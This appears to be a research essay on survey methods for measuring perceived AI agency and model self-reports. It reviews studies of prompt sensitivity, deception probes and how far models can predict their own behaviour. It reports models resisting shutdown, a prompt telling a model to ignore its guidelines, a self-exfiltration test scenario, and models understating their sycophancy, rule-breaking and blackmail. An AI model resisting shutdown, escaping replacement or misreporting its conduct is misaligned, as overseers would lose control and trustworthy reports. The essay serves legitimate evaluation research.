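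In a hypothetical survey, developers and users rate three items about the coding assistant from 0 to 100: "It makes plans", "It controls its own conduct" and "It acts autonomously". Users give all three the number that matches how much agency they see in the assistant. Developers do the same for the first two, but they take "autonomously" to mean that the program runs without someone confirming every step. Because this assistant runs that way, all the developers rate the third item 85, however much agency they see in it.

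| Agency that both groups see | Users' average score | Developers' average score | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | (20 + 20 + 85) / 3 = 41.7 | 21.7 |
| 40 | 40 | (40 + 40 + 85) / 3 = 55 | 15 |
| 80 | 80 | (80 + 80 + 85) / 3 = 81.7 | 1.7 |

In every row, the two groups have the same opinion of the assistant, but the developers score higher. The researcher can't fix this by subtracting a constant, because the gap shrinks as perceived agency rises.

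Tests of invariance have three steps and usually model the expected answer to an item as a + bθ, where θ is the underlying judgment, b is how strongly the answer depends on θ, and a is the expected answer when θ is zero.

1. The researcher checks whether the same items belong together in both groups. If developers' answers on autonomy have nothing to do with their answers on planning, the scale already fails.
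2. If the items do belong together, the researcher checks whether b is the same in both groups for each item. Comparing how strongly perceived agency relates to blame among developers and among users requires this.
3. The researcher then checks whether a is the same as well. Comparing the groups' average scores requires all three steps.

In the example, the autonomy item has a = 0 and b = 1 for users, but a = 85 and b = 0 for developers. A simple way to detect this difference is to compare the autonomy answers of developers and users who gave the same answers to the other two items. If, among people who answered 40 to both, developers answer 85 on autonomy and users answer 40, the item works differently in the two groups. The researcher can drop the item or report it separately.

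This works only if some of the items keep the same meaning across groups. If developers read all three in a technical sense and rated each 30 points higher, the result would look like a real difference of opinion. With a two-item scale, like the one Ladak and colleagues used for agency, researchers can't tell from the answers which item has shifted if only one has. The tests also need large samples, usually hundreds of people in each group, which is a serious obstacle when the respondents are engineers.

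### Giving both groups the same reference points

Anchoring vignettes help when one group may rate every system higher or lower than another group does. All respondents rate the system of interest and a few short descriptions of fictional systems. Analysts then compare each person's rating of that system with their ratings of the fictional ones.

Suppose the question is "How far does it control what it does?" Program A deletes old backups every night at a time the customer has chosen. Program B works out which files to move, notices a possible problem and waits for the customer's answer. An engineer who would say that a thermostat "controls" the heating rates A at 50, B at 75 and the coding assistant at 60. A customer rates them at 10, 60 and 30. Both people place the assistant two-fifths of the way from A to B, since (60 − 50) / (75 − 50) and (30 − 10) / (60 − 10) both equal 0.4, even though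 their ratings of it differ by 30 points.

The method assumes that everyone pictures the same programs A and B, and that each person uses the scale in the same way for the fictional programs and the real one. The first assumption can fail because an engineer may fill in technical details that a customer doesn't know about. The second fails when an engineer judges the fictional programs frankly but protects their own company's product, so vignettes don't remove bias from self-interest. Some people will also rate A above B, and the calculation makes no sense for them.

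A simpler approach is to describe the program's behaviour without using the word "agent", which prevents some misunderstandings. Cognitive interviews should include people from every group, since engineers may misread an item that customers understand as intended. Researchers can publish the results for each item as well as the total, so readers can see whether a single word accounts for the difference between groups.

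### When the products change but the question stays the same

A question's meaning can also change over time. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, has tracked US opinion since 2021. Anthis and colleagues kept the same definition of "robots/AIs" in the 2021 and 2023 waves and found that people perceived more mind in AI, and had more moral concern for it, in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, so an AIMS item about how often people interact with devices that "can choose their own behavior" might have made someone think of a robot vacuum cleaner in 2021 and a chatbot in 2023.

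The average rating of "AI" can rise because more people think of a different machine when they read the term, even if nobody changes their opinion of any machine. Suppose people always rate a robot vacuum cleaner at 20 for mind and a chatbot at 40. If 70 percent think of the vacuum cleaner when they read "AI" and 30 percent think of the chatbot, the average is 26. If a few years later 20 percent think of the vacuum cleaner and 80 percent think of the chatbot, the average is 36. Anthis and colleagues recognise that how people read such terms depends on public understanding at the time.

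A change in how respondents are recruited can also look like a change of opinion. Pauketat and colleagues report that support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023. In 2024, support was 66 percent in the national sample and 57 percent in the Prolific sample. A project that had switched to Prolific that year might have reported a fall in support.

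The institute ran another wave in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026). A survey can separate changes in opinion from changes in what "AI" brings to mind by keeping the general question and adding two more, one about which system the respondent was thinking of and one that uses the same words every year to describe a particular system's behaviour. If ratings of the described system hold steady while ratings of "AI" rise, people are probably thinking of different products. If both rise, people may have become more willing to see a mind in the same behaviour. Dreksler and colleagues' comparison would benefit from being repeated with these questions, because the responses date from May 2024 and both groups have seen very different products since then.

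## Putting the questions to AI systems

A researcher can also put the survey's questions to the coding assistant itself. This costs little, and the assistant can answer the same question in a hundred separate conversations without remembering its earlier answers. But a small change to the prompt can reverse an AI model's answers about itself, and the company that trained the model may have decided in advance what those answers should be.

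### How to question a model

1. Fix the respondent. A product name isn't enough, so the researcher records the exact version of the model. The system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) and the setting for how random its answers are also have to stay the same.
2. Write several wordings of each item, including negative ones. Negation needs care when the subject is duty. "You do not have a duty to check" says that checking is optional, while "You have a duty not to check" forbids it.
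3. Vary the order of the options and the answer format, as in a split-ballot experiment. Some versions might list "yes" first and others "no", and some might ask for a full sentence instead of one word.
4. Put each version to the model many times, always in a new conversation, since one answer may be a fluke.
5. Code every answer, including refusals and hedges. Dropping the refusals would leave only the prompts and occasions on which the model was willing to commit itself.
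6. Ask the same question about a human contractor and about another company's assistant, to see whether the model excuses only itself.

The way answers are coded can change the results. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sorted a model's answers into assertions of consciousness, denials, hedges, deflections and everything else. An answer like "I can't be certain, but as an AI I don't have feelings" is both a hedge and a denial, so its label depends on which category the coder checks for first. At one point in the study, the order of these checks changed a fifth of the labels. Šekrst also kept only the first 300 characters of each answer, and about seven in ten answers from the later versions of the model reached that limit. The finished model hedged in 12 of 1,250 stored answers, but it could have expressed doubts after the cutoff. It's safer to store whole answers and have two people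 code a sample of them independently.

### Three self-descriptions from one model

Šekrst studied OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published its training data. The version used is tiny by current standards, with about one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Šekrst gave the finished model each of these prompts 25 times.

| Prompt | Said it was conscious | Said it was not | Other |
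|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| The same question, with one word requested and hedging forbidden | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| A researcher claims that you have experiences. Is the researcher right? | 0 | 22 | 3 |

OLMo described itself as a program without consciousness when asked directly, but usually described itself as conscious when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with walks by a river or a jog through a park. These self-descriptions are incompatible, and which one the model gave depended on the prompt.

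The one-word result matters most for surveys because nothing in that prompt hinted at which answer to give. Denials fell from 23 to 15, a difference that chance would produce about 2 times in 100. A researcher who asked for one word just to make coding easier would have reported that the model denied consciousness 60 percent of the time instead of 92 percent.

Šekrst also asked ten questions about inner life, with and without a preamble telling the model that it had none. The preamble raised denials from 58.8 to 92.0 percent. A person with a headache will usually object if told they feel no pain, whereas OLMo's answers mostly followed the preamble. Šekrst accepts that people might also be swayed on the more abstract question of whether they are conscious, but has not tested this.

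Even formatting the user never sees can change the answer. Chat software adds hidden markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. When Šekrst removed them, the model's claims to have an inner life rose from 8.0 to 32.4 percent on the same ten questions. So two researchers who send identical questions through different software could get different results.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

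Developers usually build a chatbot in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant, first by imitating example dialogues and then by learning which of two answers people or a scoring system preferred. Companies rarely publish the examples, but OLMo's developers released them, along with copies of the model saved at each stage. Šekrst could therefore count how often a phrase occurred in the training text and see when the model started to use it.

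| Training text | "As an AI language model", per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| The Pile, an older pretraining collection that OLMo did not use | 0 |
| Dolma, a close approximation to OLMo's pretraining text | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues | 2,664 |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 4,907 |

Šekrst expected OLMo to learn the standard denial during pretraining, because the web pages its developers collected already contained some chatbot transcripts. To test this, Šekrst measured how likely the model was to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with particular words. After pretraining on four trillion tokens, the model gave "access" a probability of 96 percent and "feelings" about 0.1 percent. After further training on example dialogues, which contain only about 0.65 billion tokens, both were close to 25 percent. The prediction was therefore wrong, and the model learned the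 vocabulary of denial from a small set of texts that people had chosen for training.

This explains how the model phrases its denials better than why it denies having an inner life. On the ten questions, the pretrained model already denied having one 41 percent of the time, though it had barely learned to speak as an AI. The example dialogues raised the figure only to 44 percent. Training on preferred answers then raised denials to 61 percent and cut claims of an inner life from 25 to 12 percent.

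The later training made the model less likely to claim consciousness when asked directly, but more likely to do so when told to ignore its guidelines. Under that instruction, it claimed consciousness in 3 of 25 answers after training on the example dialogues and in 19 of 25 once training was complete. Šekrst takes this as a sign that the model had learned a policy for certain kinds of prompt rather than formed a belief about itself.

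The people who chose between answers during training could see only the text, so they could not have noticed if a denial was false. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Tracing the words does not rule out that something inside the model contributed to them, since people also learn from others how to talk about pain. A study of such a small model also cannot show how a large commercial assistant would answer.

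### Checking whether the denials are lies

A model that denies being conscious because of its training could be concealing what it internally represents as true. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) tested this on eight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters. It used about 50 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", about 60 on particular senses and about 80 on emotions. Each general question had versions about "you", about large language models and about humans, along with a negative form of each, which would expose a tendency to agree.

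The system prompt told each model that it was a language model and should answer only "Yes" or "No". Kaiser and Enderby then measured the probability that the model assigned to "Yes", which removes the random variation that comes with collecting repeated answers. The models consistently attributed consciousness to humans and denied that they were conscious themselves.

Kaiser and Enderby then looked for signs that the models internally treated their denials as false. As a model processes a question, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A classifier can learn which patterns go with a true answer of "yes". The simplest of the three that they used, logistic regression, calculates

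p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β·a))

where a is the list of activations at the end of the question, α and β are numbers learned from examples, and p is the estimated probability that the model takes the true answer to be "yes". The examples were questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises (yes) and whether language models can secrete digital pheromones (no).

A classifier trained only on honest answers might just learn to predict the model's next word, so Kaiser and Enderby added copies of the questions in which the system prompt told the model to always say "Yes" or always say "No", regardless of the truth. They also asked the models whether they knew things that their training discourages them from admitting, such as how to make weapons, and assumed the right answer was "yes". That assumption is safer for a model with 120 billion parameters than for one with 0.6 billion,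 which may not know.

The classifiers gave no clear sign that the denials of sentience were untruthful. This counts against the idea that the models were hiding a belief that they are conscious, but it does not show that the denials are correct. Someone who grew up believing that their family came from Norway can say so without lying and still be wrong. Similarly, training could have changed both what a model says and what it represents as true.

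These models still denied consciousness when limited to one word, whereas OLMo did not in nine of its 25 answers, so the one-word limit does not change every model's answers. However, the instruction "You are a language model" may have helped trigger the trained denial. A different kind of prompt has produced the opposite answer in larger models. Kaiser and Enderby describe an experiment by Berg and colleagues that told models to "focus on focus itself" and then asked about subjective experience. According to *Claude and performative uncertainty*, two versions of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, reported experience in 0 to 2 percent of control conversations and in 100 percent after this instruction.

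Berg and colleagues also suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play in a Llama model, and it claimed to be conscious more often. That could mean that its usual denials are a kind of act. Šekrst suggests instead that the model was reproducing the way people write about their own experience. Manipulating such features is a different test from Kaiser and Enderby's, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

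### Why a thousand answers can be worth twenty

Sampling a model repeatedly can make survey results look more precise than they are. Suppose a researcher writes ten wordings of "Did you have a duty to check?" and puts each one to the same model 100 times. If 600 of the 1,000 answers are "yes", the usual formula for a survey of 1,000 people gives 60 percent, plus or minus 3 points. But answers to the same wording tend to be similar, so collecting more of them reveals little about how the model would respond to a different wording.

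The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between wordings. It is 0 when the wording makes no difference and 1 when the model always gives the same answer to the same wording. If five of ten wordings each got 85 percent "yes" answers and the other five each got 15 percent, ρ would be about 0.5.

The design effect is the factor by which this similarity reduces the useful sample size. With m answers to each wording, it is

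1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5

Dividing 1,000 by 50.5 gives about 20 effective observations. The margin of error around 60 percent is then about 22 points instead of 3, so the researcher cannot tell whether the model would agree with most wordings of this kind.

Asking each question more often hardly helps.

| Wordings | Answers to each | Total answers | Design effect | Effective observations |
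|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 |

With ten wordings and an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10 / 0.5, or 20, however many answers are collected. Spreading 1,000 answers over 100 wordings instead of ten gives about nine times as much information, provided the wordings are not near-copies of each other.

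The assumed value of 0.5 is not extreme. Denials in response to the four OLMo prompts in the table above ranged from 6 to 23 out of 25, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.37. Šekrst chose some of those prompts to shift the answer, so answers to ordinary paraphrases might vary less. A researcher can estimate the correlation from the survey's own data.

Twenty-five answers are still a reasonable basis for estimating how OLMo responds to one exact prompt, and for comparing responses to that prompt with responses to another. To claim that asking for a one-word answer reduces denials in general, a researcher would need many pairs of prompts that differ only in that request.

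All 20 effective observations also come from one model, so they can't show how models in general would answer. Surveying more models helps less if they come from the same company or learned from the same examples. Šekrst describes a survey by DeTure of 115 models from more than 25 providers. If each provider trains all its models to describe themselves the same way, the survey contains closer to 25 independent cases than 115.

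### When the company chooses the self-description

Some companies say publicly how they want a model to describe itself. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants Claude to have and says that its content "directly shapes Claude’s behavior". It calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" and encourages Claude to explore questions about its own existence with curiosity.

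Anthropic argues that it can't avoid influencing how Claude sees itself, because leaving the matter alone would also influence it. The company expects a stable identity to make Claude's behaviour safer and more predictable, and does not want Claude to hide any internal states it might have. It says it is uncertain because consciousness remains unexplained and Claude is like humans and animals in some ways but unlike them in others, in an unusual mixture. Spider's Web's *Nie cierpi, nie czuje i nie ma praw* (2026) summarises the approach as taking precautions that take little effort in case the models matter morally.

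Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, considers this dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he calls the reasoning circular because Anthropic trains Claude on the idea that it might be a moral patient, Claude repeats the idea, and people then take its words as a sign of an inner life. He also objects that the document teaches Claude to imitate human traits, and argues that consciousness very likely depends on biology. He worries most that a system that has learned to think it may have rights could put its own interests first and resist human oversight.

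Suleyman's case is strong on Claude's statements. If Claude expresses uncertainty because it was trained to, those statements are not independent evidence of anything inside the model. Joshua Batson, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, makes much the same point in Scientific American, arguing that no conversation with a model could settle whether it is conscious. But the constitution's reasons for uncertainty do not depend on what Claude says, so Suleyman needs his separate argument from biology to answer them.

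It is harder to say who is right about control. In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, Suleyman cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials. The tests don't show that talk of moral status in training causes such behaviour. The constitution also ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other ethical values. A fair test would be to train two copies of a model that differ only in what they learn about their own nature, and compare how often each resists shutdown.

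Suleyman wants companies to keep speculation about an AI system's inner life out of training and publish it separately for review, according to The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026). Training would still shape how the model describes itself. In an August 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), he called for AI that does not claim to have experiences or emotions such as shame and guilt, which is also a self-description chosen by a developer. Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* reports his remark that "there is no neutral self-expression" of what an AI system is, which applies to denials as much as to claims. In November 2026, the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* reported that he would change his mind if new evidence emerged, though by his own argument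 that evidence would have to be something other than the model's statements about itself.

Microsoft and Anthropic both have money at stake. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* notes that the two compete, and Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that commercial incentives might affect which traits the company encourages.

### From consciousness to duty

Šekrst and Kaiser and Enderby asked models about consciousness and feelings, so their results do not show what the models would say about their own agency, responsibility or duties. A model, like a human respondent, could deny that the model has feelings and still say that it should have checked before deleting a folder.

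Training can also shape answers about duty. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude, "like any agent", can make mistakes and should take ownership of them. It also says Claude should feel free to refuse instructions as a conscientious objector. Suleyman dislikes that phrase because it comes from the protection of human conscience, and he fears that Claude might one day use the role to argue for its own rights. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* describes the constitution as inviting Claude to see itself as a free agent, one that acts on values it endorses after reflection. The constitution leaves open what Claude and Anthropic owe each other.

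According to hugobowne in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic gave four Claude models the full text of the constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. That question bears more directly on obligation than "Are you conscious?" does. But a model trained on the document could endorse it because of that training, and repeating the question does not rule this out.

Suppose a researcher asks two coding assistants whether they failed in a duty by deleting the customer's folder. One has learned to take responsibility for its mistakes and replies that it should have checked, while the other has learned to present itself as a tool and replies that the software lacked a confirmation step. The answers may differ only because the two companies have different policies, even though they look like a disagreement about responsibility.

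A researcher with access to the training data could apply Šekrst's method by counting phrases such as "I should have checked" and "my mistake" in the example dialogues and testing the model before and after it learns from them. The researcher could also use Kaiser and Enderby's format, asking "Is it true that you have a duty to check before deleting a customer's files?" and then repeating the question about other AI assistants and human contractors. Their classifiers would be harder to adapt because people disagree about many duties, whereas whether humans can get bruises has a known answer. The training examples would have to come from uncontroversial cases, such as whether a babysitter has a duty to watch the child.

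## Testing whether an AI system's answers are about itself

Suppose the coding assistant says in every conversation, however the question is worded, that it would check before deleting a customer's files. The consistency rules out a fluke, but the assistant could still be describing AI assistants in general, or repeating a kind of sentence that its training rewarded. Similarly, readers often feel that their horoscope fits them, and one way to test whether it is really about them is to see whether it fits everyone else equally well.

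### Comparing predictions with behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often each language model did something in various situations and asked the model to predict its own rates. They then asked the same question about AI agents in general.

Nine evaluations measured behaviour, most of them built on public benchmarks. One tests accuracy on exam questions, and another demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole. Others test whether a model gives in to a user who is wrong, picks an answer it believes is false because it scores more points, uses a forbidden tool, lies under pressure, or resorts to acts such as blackmail. The last two use a simulated airline help desk to count how often the model breaks company policy and how often it hands the customer to a human.

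The twelve entries came from six labs. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were three larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each entered once with reasoning off and once with reasoning set to low.

The evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to the user, shows how the method works.

1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 exam subjects.
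2. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is correct. The measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.
3. The researchers describe the situation and ask the model in how many out of 100 such cases it would change its answer.
4. They correlate the predicted rates with the measured ones across 23 subjects that they had set aside for the final test.

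A correlation ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If a model predicts 10, 20 and 30 percent when the true rates are 40, 50 and 60 percent, it gets a perfect 1, because its predictions rise in step with the true rates from its weakest subject to its strongest. A model that gives the same prediction for every subject gets 0.

Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject, but it did give in, and more often in some subjects than in others. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with its behaviour. The other models' average rate of giving in had a correlation of 0.37 with Llama's behaviour.

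### How high the correlation could go

The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach with the measured rates. It is below 1 because chance affects the measurements.

Suppose a model gives in 50 percent of the time on average, and its true rate varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. With 20 questions per subject, chance adds a variance of about 105. The reliability of the measured rates is then 400 / 505, or 0.79, and the highest correlation a prediction could be expected to reach with them is the square root of that, 0.89. With only five questions per subject, the reliability falls to 0.49 and this ceiling to 0.70, so a correlation of 0.35 would be half the maximum.

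Blandfort and Pawar dropped every combination of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5. They also had to drop those in which the model never showed the tested behavior, since there was no variation to predict, so a model gets no credit for correctly saying "never". In the evaluation with forbidden tools, every model said that it would never use one. GPT-5.5 never did in the ten test conditions, so its answer was right. Others did so often, and the models that remained in the analysis understated their rate by 42 points on average. Because models gave the same answer whether or not it was true, it could not be used to identify which models to trust.

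### Taking the model out of the question

The table gives the average correlation with a model's measured behaviour across all the evaluations.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking the model about itself instead of asking the general question did not. With the items in view, the difference between the self-question and the general question had a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.10 to 0.03, so any advantage of the self-question is small.

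Averaging probably accounts for part of the 0.35, which looks like the most damaging figure because it seems to mean that other models' answers describe a model better than its own do. Averaging cancels out random errors in the individual answers. Blandfort and Pawar also made a comparison that avoids this problem, scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others, so they fit every model about equally well.

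Models did no better with their own records. When they were given their measured rates in some situations and asked to predict the rest, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model given the same records, reached 0.28. It may just be better at interpreting records, so the researchers also had six models read each other's records. The models predicted their own behaviour from their own records no better than they predicted other models' behaviour from those models' records.

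How much these results mean depends on how much the models differ. In the exam evaluation, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was particular to a model, because all the models found the same subjects hard. A model therefore had almost nothing to know about itself that wasn't also true of the others. In the airline policy evaluation, the share was about 97 percent, yet self-predictions reached only 0.11 even when the models could see the test material. This result is limited because the models saw only the start of each conversation and had to guess how it would develop.

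After the researchers allowed for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact items still correlated weakly with the model's own behaviour (0.12, 95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect slight self-knowledge, or the predictions could draw on something about the items that the other models' average behaviour doesn't reflect. The larger models' plain self-reports were no more accurate than those of the smaller ones, but the interval for the difference, −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

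### A flattering answer, or a statement of policy

Asking a model about itself changed its predictions but did not improve them. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful conduct, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models had the exact items. In the exam evaluation, where a high rate reflects well on the model, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

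Models' predictions about themselves can be lower than their predictions about AI agents in general and still be more accurate. When models predicted how often they would pick a false answer to earn points, their self-reports were only 2 percentage points too low on average, while their predictions for AI agents in general were 31 percentage points too high. In most of the other harmful cases, however, the self-reports were well below the measured rates.

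Models may also be answering a different question, by stating a rule ("I would not") when asked to estimate a frequency ("about 30 in 100"). Similarly, someone who says "I don't eat between meals" may be sincerely stating a rule that they regularly break. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of answers were exactly 0 when the question was about "you", compared with 49 percent when the researchers changed only the subject to a typical AI agent.

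Models denied misconduct more often when it was described more explicitly. One Gemini model predicted that it would take the higher-scoring option 75 percent of the time when the description was vague, but 0 percent when it was clear that this meant giving a wrong answer for points. For one DeepSeek model, the figure fell from 44 to 8 percent. A survey about duties would be especially prone to this effect, because words like "duty" and "fault" make the respectable answer obvious.

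### Where other studies find self-knowledge

Several studies have found some self-knowledge in models, mostly by testing for something narrower. Blandfort and Pawar describe work by Binder and colleagues (2025), who trained models to predict properties of their own next answer, such as its second word. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access to themselves. In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that models can to some extent detect states of their own internal activations, and that more capable models do this better. Other researchers, including Slama and colleagues in 2026, have found that models' stated preferences predict their behavior in particular settings.

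These results can be compatible with the failure to predict rates. When a model reads a question, the computation that will produce its answer is already under way, so training could connect that computation to a report about the answer. No such computation is under way for the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Similarly, people can know what they are about to say but have little idea how often they interrupt others.

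Blandfort and Pawar tried to train the missing knowledge into four models, using records of how readily each one endorsed various behaviours when that meant answering "yes" rather than "no". The training had some success. On types of question left out of the training, the correlation between Gemma's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.76 to about 0.95. But the training also changed the models' behaviour. Llama's shifted about five times as much as Gemma's, so its answers partly described how it had behaved before training. The improvement did not reliably extend to other kinds of behaviour, and models that learned to predict single answers got no better at predicting rates.

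An experiment could reconcile the findings by asking the same models both kinds of question with the same controls. If a model predicted its next answer better than other models could, but had no such advantage in predicting its rates, both sets of findings would be correct for the kind of question they tested. If it had no advantage on either, the earlier studies had probably measured knowledge that models share. The preference studies need the same check, because a model could state a preference that most AI assistants have and then act on it as most of them do.

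### Giving models questionnaires written for people

Psychologists' questionnaires seem to avoid the need to ask for rates, because they infer a trait from agreement with many statements. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women to test sexism, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city to test racism, and advised people facing dilemmas to test moral values.

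When the statements were reworded, all but a few of the models were about as consistent as 150 human participants. Reversing the order of the answer options made the models much less consistent, and one small Qwen model kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test.

Scores on the different tests were related to each other roughly as they are in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47. This is weak evidence because only 17 models were tested. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.78, and that assumes models from the same company are independent.

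The scores did not predict behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations with the tasks were negative, so models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women dwelt on warmth and generosity, a kind of stereotype that can hurt a candidate. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger caution learned in training, while a request for a letter does not.

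With 16 models in this comparison, chance could produce correlations as large as 0.5 in either direction, so the negative sign is weak evidence of a truly negative relationship. The study also used only one task per trait, and another task might have matched the scores better. Still, using such a score to choose a safe model requires evidence of a positive relationship, and the study found at best a weak one.

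*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. Most such tests question a bare language model, but an AI agent also has a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with information and turns its output into actions. In one of the paper's examples, a questionnaire tells the model that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will copy itself to escape. A working agent would instead receive a stream of office chat about lunch, a fire-safety document, a list of files and a cheerful email saying that the company will switch to a new version of the model the next day. The agent would have to notice the email, infer that it was going to be replaced and think of copying itself without being offered that option.

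A survey question about the deleted folder differs in the same way from the deletion itself. "Would you check whether the folder was in use?" mentions a check that the assistant might overlook when deleting the folder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their case is preliminary, and that whether a model's answers carry over to an agent built on it is an open empirical question.

### Why consistent answers can fail to predict anything

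Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave four older models from OpenAI and Meta a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, which asked how useful and easy to use the recommendations were and whether the respondent would keep buying from Amazon. They ran it 500 times on each model and compared the results with 248 people's answers. Cronbach's alphas for GPT-4o were between 0.91 and 0.96, higher than in the human sample, and Li and colleagues report that the models generally met their validity criteria.

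The method could have produced much of this consistency. The models' answers varied too little for statistical analysis, so the researchers began each run by assigning a random answer from 1 to 7 to one question. The model then answered the other questions one at a time, with all the previous answers in view. A model that matched its later answers to the first would respond like an unenthusiastic shopper after a random 2 for usefulness and like a keen one after a 7.

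A simplified example shows how far this can go. A random number from 1 to 7 has a variance of 4. Suppose that each of five answers equals that number plus an unrelated error with a variance of 1, ignoring the ends of the scale. Any two answers then correlate at 4 / 5, or 0.80, and alpha is

5 × 0.80 / (1 + 4 × 0.80) = 0.95

That is close to GPT-4o's alpha of 0.96 on the five usefulness items, even though the example's respondent has no opinion about Amazon. The real procedure was less direct because the random answer could belong to any of the 13 questions, but the example shows that a high alpha does not require a stable attitude.

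Alpha measures only how well the answers to a questionnaire agree with each other. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes other ways a model can give consistent answers without having the trait. It may have seen the questionnaire in its training data and reproduce the usual pattern of answers. Or its training may have rewarded agreeable answers, which pushes its ratings on all the socially desirable items towards the top of the scale. Lin compares the result to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which would give the same maximum reading every time.

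Li and colleagues also report predictive validity, but they only predicted answers to another part of the questionnaire. GPT-4o's ratings of usefulness and ease of use explained 44 percent of the variation in its stated intention to buy. No model bought anything, and a model without an account or money could not have done so. The results give little evidence about the models' own tendencies. They are better evidence that the models have learned which opinions tend to go together in shoppers, which is a real ability and fits the researchers' aim of studying psychological reasoning.

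Reliability still matters, because random error weakens any correlation with behaviour, but it is not enough. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) therefore requires studies that make claims about a model itself to provide evidence on consistency, on how the model produces its answers, and on how the scores relate to other measures.

### Stating a duty, recognising it and honouring it

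"Does the assistant accept that it ought to check before deleting files?" can mean three things. The assistant may say that it has this duty. It may recognise that the duty applies in a particular workspace. And it may actually check when doing so conflicts with another goal, such as meeting a deadline.

A person can have any of these without the others. A babysitter may sincerely promise never to leave the child alone but not realize that taking a long phone call in the garden would break that promise. Another may realize this and take the call anyway. A third may never have thought about duties but still come back inside when the phone rings.

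The airline evaluation comes closest to testing the third. The model plays a customer service agent with about 1,300 words of company policy in its instructions, and a simulated customer keeps demanding something the policy forbids. The software doesn't block the forbidden change, so the model itself has to refuse. Blandfort and Pawar counted how often each model made the change. Self-reports had a correlation of 0.01 with the violations. Other models' behaviour didn't predict them either, with a correlation of −0.09, so learning which rules a given model would break required observing that model. With only seven test tasks, the figure for any single model is very imprecise, though the average over eleven entries is less so.

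The evaluation did not check whether a model that broke a rule had recognised that the rule applied. The model might have misread the policy, or it might have understood the policy and given in to the customer. Only in the second case would it have failed to honour a duty it had recognised.

### A test for the coding assistant

A researcher could measure all three with the same set of cases. Each case would include a realistic workspace of files, logs and messages, and a request to free up space. In half the cases, some detail would suggest that a folder was still in use. In the other half, no check would be needed, so an assistant that always said "check first" would not get full marks for recognition.

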